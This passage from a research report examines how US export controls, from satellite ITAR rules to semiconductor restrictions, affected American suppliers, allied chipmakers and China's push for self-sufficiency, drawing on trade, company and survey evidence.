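| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% | Commercial satellite manufacturing |
| Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05, then 69% in 2013 | Satellite manufacturing |

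According to the record of a 2009 US House hearing, the US share of communications satellites built for geostationary orbit had fallen much less, by 10 per cent since 1998. The measures clearly differ, and the fall from 73 to 25 per cent is at the extreme end of the range.

Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt that the controls caused most of the decline. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and Europe and China were building up their space industries anyway. Manufacturers also book a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the US share had fallen by 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, mainly because of the controls. If that study counted revenue in the same way, customers had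 ordered most of the satellites it covered before the rules changed.

Customers ordered the satellites launched in 2013 well after the 1999 change, while ITAR still applied, yet the American share was higher than before the change. It might have been higher still without the controls, but the controls had not caused a permanent decline.

Some foreign companies tried to design products without American parts. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, so that customers could use Chinese rockets without American permission, and the first one flew in 2005. US investigators later found that the best-selling model, by then a product of Thales Alenia Space, had always contained controlled American parts, for which suppliers such as Aeroflex in New York had failed to get licences. Thales had abandoned the range by 2013. A chipmaking machine also contains parts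 from many suppliers, so its maker could misjudge its legal position in the same way.

The US government twice surveyed American space companies about the controls. In the first, by the Air Force and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007), companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 per cent of US space revenue, according to Hoffner. In the second, from 2014, 257 companies (22.5 per cent) said the rules had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products, and 23 (1.9 per cent) said they had moved production or research abroad. These companies were guessing at their customers' motives, and many wanted looser rules. Still, the answers suggest that foreign organisations avoided American products more often than American companies moved work abroad.

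Young's view seems the fairest, that other countries would have developed their own space industries eventually but US controls made them do it sooner. This supports Chorzempa's warning that export controls push others away from American technology, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Korean plants in China

The October 2022 controls brought South Korean chipmakers losses and gains. Chorzempa (2023), in *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, reports that these companies made around 40 per cent of their memory chips in China, in plants that need foreign machines and servicing. He thought Washington was unlikely to shut the plants down but would refuse the technology to upgrade them. The plants would then become uncompetitive within a few years, and their owners would have to close or sell them.

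The controls also held back the Koreans' Chinese competitors in memory chips, a benefit that a simple count of lost business leaves out. A company may therefore dislike American jurisdiction over its plants and still want the system to survive. American subsidies give it another reason to want this. Triolo (2024), in *South Korea*, notes that Samsung was seeking money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that supports chip factories in the United States, while US controls threatened its business in China.

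Washington at first gave the Korean plants waivers, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy says spared South Korea's economy a major shock. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the companies' open-ended permission to bring in American equipment, effective at the end of the year, and then approved supplies for 2026 on an annual basis. The plants have so far kept running, as Chorzempa expected. But their owners now depend on a decision that Washington can change every year, which gives them a reason to invest elsewhere and perhaps to look for machines that need no American permission.

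The Alliance for Securing Democracy takes a more favourable view of unilateral controls, arguing that they can push hesitant allies into action. It notes that Seoul, despite early reservations, joined Washington in working groups on export controls and on a long-term exit from the Chinese plants. This is evidence of cooperation between governments, but Korean companies could be reducing their use of American machines at the same time.

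### Using leverage or keeping it

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security wrote in War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023) that in October 2022 Washington bet that damaging China's advanced technology immediately was worth more than keeping leverage for later. Washington assumed that China could not develop equivalents of its own. Kilcrease thought this was true in the short term but much less certain in the long term, especially if foreign companies could supply what American companies no longer sold.

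The case for acting early is strongest if American leverage is shrinking anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that China's dependence on American machines falls by 10 per cent a year without controls and by 20 per cent a year with them. After ten years, about 35 per cent of the original dependence would remain without controls and 11 per cent with them. Controls would therefore reduce Washington's leverage after ten years by about a quarter of its present level, but would deny China the best American machines during that time. Chorzempa's warning is stronger if China's dependence would otherwise have lasted, or if the controls also drive away customers in allied countries.

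A government loses some leverage when it makes a credible threat, even if it later relents or never carries the threat out. ZTE regained access to American goods within months, but the episode still alarmed Beijing. Korean companies looked for alternatives to Japanese chemicals even though Japan never stopped selling them.

Bown ended his Huawei paper by asking whether a middle course might have been wiser, in which the United States sold China all but the most sophisticated chips but withheld the machines and software for making them. American companies would have kept revenue for research, and Chinese manufacturers would have stayed dependent on American chips. This might have reduced the need for the subsidies Congress was already considering, although Bown and Wang (2024) point to other reasons for subsidies, including the concentration of chip production in East Asia. But with the controls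 on machines still in place, the middle course would have done little to reassure a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker worried about its American parts. Bown left open whether it could have lasted through continuing political conflict.

Allied cooperation has partly met Kilcrease's condition. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), she called the Dutch and Japanese decision to adopt chip controls a political success, but added that neither country ever matched every American rule, including the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

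### What the cases leave out

Bown and Chorzempa study severe controls on prominent targets, so their cases provide little evidence about companies facing a milder or more distant risk. Huawei's suppliers had months to decide, whereas a toolmaker may take years to test and introduce a new part. Researchers also cannot observe how the satellite industry would have fared in the 2000s without ITAR, or what the Chinese chip industry would look like today without the ZTE order.

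The cases are weakest as evidence of how often companies design American parts out of their products. Alcatel advertised the removal of American parts from its satellite because customers would pay for it, and the satellite later turned out to contain some. A Japanese toolmaker that replaced an American valve in 2023, for example, would have had little reason to announce it and would not appear in these studies.

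## What trade figures, company data and surveys show

Industry-wide statistics might show changes that companies never announced. Economists have looked for the effects of the controls in customs records, company accounts and surveys. Customs records can show backfilling, because they give the value of the machines each country ships to China, but not designing out.

### Exports to China

The widest trade study is *Throwing sand in the chips*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used data on monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore between January 2017 and August 2024. They tested four rounds of US controls on China, from June 2020 to November 2023, and left out controls on individual companies such as Huawei.

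Their method compares sales to China with sales elsewhere, for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Suppose sales of controlled machines rise by 80 per cent to China and by 20 per cent elsewhere. Sales to China have then grown by a factor of 1.5 relative to sales elsewhere (1.8 ÷ 1.2). If the same ratio for uncontrolled products is 1.2, the estimated effect of the controls is a 25 per cent rise in sales to China (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

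By this measure, the controls raised equipment exports to China from countries other than the United States by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. Kim and Cho's *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* makes a similar comparison with South Korean customs data from January 2018 to March 2024. It uses finer product categories and finds losses after the October 2022 controls.

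| Exports to China from | Goods | Estimated effect of the controls | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips | −22% | Bonnet and colleagues |
| United States | Equipment | No significant change | Bonnet and colleagues |
| European Union | Equipment | +139% | Bonnet and colleagues |
| Singapore | Equipment | +94% | Bonnet and colleagues |
| Japan | Equipment | +65% | Bonnet and colleagues |
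| Taiwan | Equipment | −38% | Bonnet and colleagues |
| Taiwan | Chips | −26% | Bonnet and colleagues |
| South Korea | All chips | −14% | Kim and Cho |
| South Korea | Memory chips | −32% | Kim and Cho |

Much of the rise in foreign toolmakers' equipment exports to China probably came from China buying far more machines in total, rather than from backfilling. China's equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, and American exporters missed most of the growth. But American equipment exports to China did not fall significantly, so foreign toolmakers cannot mainly have been taking over orders that American ones had lost.

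The European figure is the hardest to attribute to backfilling because ASML, which dominates European exports of chipmaking equipment, has no American rival in lithography. Chinese factories were also stocking up before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. Backfilling is a more plausible explanation for Japan, since Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research.

Singapore's exports may partly reflect American companies making machines abroad. Applied Materials has a large factory there, and customs records list machines under the country they ship from, regardless of who owns the factory. American equipment exports to China came to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Applied Materials alone reported $8.53 billion of revenue from China in its 2025 financial year. The years differ and the revenue includes more than machines, but trade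 statistics clearly miss a good deal of American companies' business in China.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The method cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from that of a Chinese investment drive that happened to favour the same machines. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, the estimated rise fell from 66 to about 37 per cent but remained statistically significant.

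### Why some countries gained and others lost

Most of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when chips and equipment are considered separately. The European and Japanese gains were in equipment, while the Korean losses were in chips. Kim and Cho also summarise two studies that found Japanese losses, but in goods other than chipmaking equipment. Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) found that the August 2020 rule on Huawei hurt Japanese exports of mobile phones and wireless network devices. Ando and colleagues (2024) found that Huawei's Entity List entry substantially reduced Japanese exports to China through the company's supply chain.

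The scope of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) explains much of this pattern. The rule already covered foreign-made chips for Huawei, but the US did not extend it to foreign chipmaking equipment until after all these data end. European and Japanese toolmakers were therefore fairly free to sell while their exports rose.

The European study also leaves out the measures against Huawei, so it misses the losses that the Japanese studies were designed to find. An earlier study by Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared American exports to China and to other countries between 2017 and 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they expected, but their data stop before the October 2022 controls.

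Hayakawa (2024), also summarised by Kim and Cho, found that Korean chip exports to China fell after August 2020, whereas Kim and Cho found no significant change until October 2022. Hayakawa also found that American equipment exports fell after October 2022, but Bonnet and colleagues did not. One weakness of the Korean estimate is that about 92 per cent of Korean chip exports to China fall into categories on the US control list, which leaves few uncontrolled chips for comparison.

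The average price of the memory chips that Korean exporters sent to China fell by about 35 per cent, with no clear change in the number. Kim and Cho conclude that the exporters switched to simpler chips to avoid the controls. This is a way of adapting to American jurisdiction, and it involves none of the four kinds of escape.

Russia offers a rough test of Chorzempa's argument for coalitions. In the European study, controlled chip exports to Russia from countries other than the United States fell by more than 90 per cent. Those governments had imposed their own sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine, so the US controls cannot account for the whole fall. By contrast, equipment sales to China rose, and the allies joined the controls there late and only in part.

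### American suppliers and their customers

Company data, unlike customs records, can show whether customers leave American suppliers. In the best-known study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers had gone onto a US restriction list with exporters of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers had not. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York issued the study in April 2024 and a revised version in February 2025.

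The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Their shares lost 2.5 per cent of their value within 20 trading days, a total of $130 billion. They also became more cautious than the law required, ending more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list and starting fewer new ones.

Investment held steady. In *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the researchers take this as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term opportunities. It counts against the prediction that lost Chinese sales would send American companies into decline, but that prediction was about research, and capital spending mostly goes to buildings and machines. Another study, cited by Bonnet and colleagues, found that American suppliers of controlled products innovated less.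 The company accounts used in the New York Fed research also end in 2022, so they contain very little about the October 2022 controls.

The $130 billion estimate pools 250 cases from 2010 to 2022 in which a supplier's customer was put on a list, though CSIS attributes the loss to the October 2022 announcement. The affected suppliers found no new customers in allied countries, and CSIS suggests this may be because companies there have begun to avoid American suppliers. A simpler explanation is that a company selling specialised parts cannot quickly find another buyer. The share of customers in Europe and allied Asian countries did not change significantly.

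That result is the closest these data come to a test of designing out, and it shows no sign of a large move away from American suppliers. It would miss a small one, because the database records which companies trade with each other but not which parts they buy. If a Dutch toolmaker replaced an American laser but kept buying American valves from the same supplier, the recorded relationship would not change.

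The evidence for two other kinds of escape is stronger. Chinese companies on the lists formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, which is a move towards self-sufficiency. Revenue rose at non-US suppliers that already sold to those companies, especially suppliers in allied countries, which suggests backfilling. The researchers treated these foreign suppliers as exempt from US controls, although the FDPR covered some of them, so the estimated gain is, if anything, too small.

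### What American companies report

In the US-China Business Council's 2022 survey, 45 per cent of companies said they had lost sales because customers feared their supply would be cut off. This supports a central part of the four scholars' case, that customers may leave before Washington has banned any sales. However, the council's members are American companies that do business in China, so most of the worried customers were probably Chinese. The figure also doesn't show how much business each company lost.

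The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published a series of reports on what it calls "designing out". In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch define this as switching from US technology to alternative sources. They distinguish it from "designing around", which means inventing something that makes the US technology unnecessary. One example of designing around is advanced packaging, in which a manufacturer combines several chips closely enough to make up for some of the weakness of each.

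Most of the companies in the series are Chinese, so most of what CSIS calls "designing out" is really self-sufficiency or backfilling. The series therefore provides much less evidence of foreign companies escaping American jurisdiction than the term suggests.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich make the strongest claims in their November 2024 equipment report. They argue that US controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop buying American machines, and that toolmakers in third countries have used the controls to win Chinese customers. The American toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for the report, and both would gain from looser controls. The customs data support the report's account of growing third-country sales better than its account of American losses.

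The report on chip-design software reaches a milder conclusion, even though its backers include a design-software trade group. Reinsch and Junusova think shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement of the controls threaten US economic security more than designing out does. According to a summary by the news site 鉅亨網, the three leading suppliers, which the report counts as American, held about 80 per cent of the Chinese market in 2023, down from 90 per cent six years earlier. Chinese software covered only about 70 per cent of the types of tool designers need.

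A sudden cut-off can speed up a slow decline like this. In May 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of design software to China, then lifted the ban just over a month later. The Wire China reported that Chinese developers benefited. The ban was too short to do much damage to Chinese chip design, but it gave Chinese customers a reason to keep a domestic product in reserve.

### Korean tests of Chinese machines

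The clearest recent report of companies outside China preparing to replace American technology is Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported that the two Korean memory makers had begun testing etching machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC about two years earlier. The machines were for possible use in the companies' Chinese factories, which rely heavily on equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Samsung denied testing AMEC equipment for its Chinese plant, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

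The reported motive closely matches Farrell and Newman's theory. Washington still lets the companies bring in American machines, but they fear it will one day forbid servicing and repairs as well. They want the Chinese machines as a reserve to keep existing production lines running. Price may also be a motive, since Chinese machines can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones.

Even so, this is not yet designing out American technology. The companies had not decided to use the machines widely, and replacing their American etching machines would leave plenty of other American equipment in the factories, so the FDPR could still cover the chips. The switch would protect the Korean companies against breakdowns that American engineers are not allowed to repair.

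A month earlier, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, had reported almost the opposite. The two companies were reportedly replacing some Chinese machines with Korean, American and other ones, also because they feared tighter US controls. Both reports could be true if the companies are keeping Chinese machines in their plants in China and removing them elsewhere. Reuters said it was unclear whether either company would install Chinese equipment in South Korea, where they would worry about security and their intellectual property. American toolmakers may therefore lose orders in Wuxi but gain some in South Korea because of the same fear of US controls.

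Two reports about the same two companies cannot show how common such plans are. One reason to expect few completed cases so far is that, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*, no country could yet make chips or chipmaking equipment entirely without American technology. The paper added, however, that in this industry the short run lasts only a few years.

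### China's earlier drive for self-sufficiency

China might have replaced American technology even without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Beijing was already pursuing domestic chipmaking equipment in a 2006 plan and a 2015 roadmap. AMEC received money in 2015 from the Big Fund, the state's main chip fund. The Made in China 2025 programme aimed for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the Chinese chip market by 2025. The Big Fund spent about $20 billion in its first phase and started a second phase of about $28 billion in 2019, before most of the controls existed.

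CSIS adds that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. This shows that the controls were not necessary for Chinese progress, but not that they had no effect. Washington chose to control the technologies that China found hardest to copy, so progress there would have been slower in any case.

The New York Fed study is a better test because it compares Chinese companies on the US lists with Chinese companies that were not listed. Both groups were subject to the same industrial policy, but the listed companies added more Chinese suppliers after they were listed. The two groups had not been diverging beforehand. Beijing may have put more pressure on listed companies to buy Chinese, but that pressure could have been a response to the listing.

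William Reinsch, who led the CSIS series, takes a position between the two in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, arguing that the controls accelerated China's policy without changing it. This fits the evidence best. It also means that the controls caused part of the growth of China's toolmakers since 2019, but no study has convincingly separated that part from the growth that would have happened anyway.

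### China's dependence in late 2026

Chinese toolmakers have grown fast. Naura, the largest, took in 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. Competition among them has pushed down prices and profits. Reuters reports a Deutsche Bank estimate that Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research could together take 25 to 30 per cent of China's $28 billion equipment market in 2026. Excluding lithography and measuring equipment, the Chinese share could approach 40 per cent.

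Foreign companies still sell most of the machines that Chinese factories buy and nearly all of the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese toolmakers matter much less outside China. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) calls their share of the world market modest and says that American, Dutch and Japanese companies still dominate, particularly in the most advanced chips.

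China also makes many more chips than it used to. Bonnet and colleagues report that its share of world output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, probably because factories planned years earlier had opened. The figure combines advanced chips with the older kinds used in cars and household appliances. Those older chips were largely outside the controls, so the rise is little help in judging whether China can do without foreign AI chips.

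Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, suggests that it will accept some delay in AI to become self-sufficient. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January 2026 that the chips were not permitted, and Beijing later reportedly gave a few large technology companies conditional approval to buy them. These limits suggest that Beijing is not fully confident in Chinese chips but has some hope that they can replace foreign ones.

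Chinese AI companies still depend on American chips, including those they rent abroad. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026. The new remote-access rule threatens that access. If the forecast is right, Washington still has considerable leverage over Moonshot, which therefore has a strong reason to look for chips that Washington cannot control.
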